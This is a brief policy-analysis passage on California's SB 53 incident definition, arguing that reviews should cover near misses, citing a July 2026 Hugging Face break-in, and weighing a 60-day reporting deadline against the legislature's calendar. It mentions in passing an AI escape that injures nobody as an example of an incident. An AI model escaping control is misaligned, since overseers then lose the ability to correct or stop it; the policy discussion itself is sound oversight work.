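The Hugging Face break-in should have started a review in July 2026, but a review tied to SB 53's definition of an incident would not have begun. The rule would therefore have to cover near misses, such as an escape that injures nobody.

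With a broader definition and a 60-day deadline, California would have had its findings by late September, about eight weeks before the governor's report appeared. But the legislature had already adjourned by then, so the earlier findings would have made little difference unless some official had the power to act on them.
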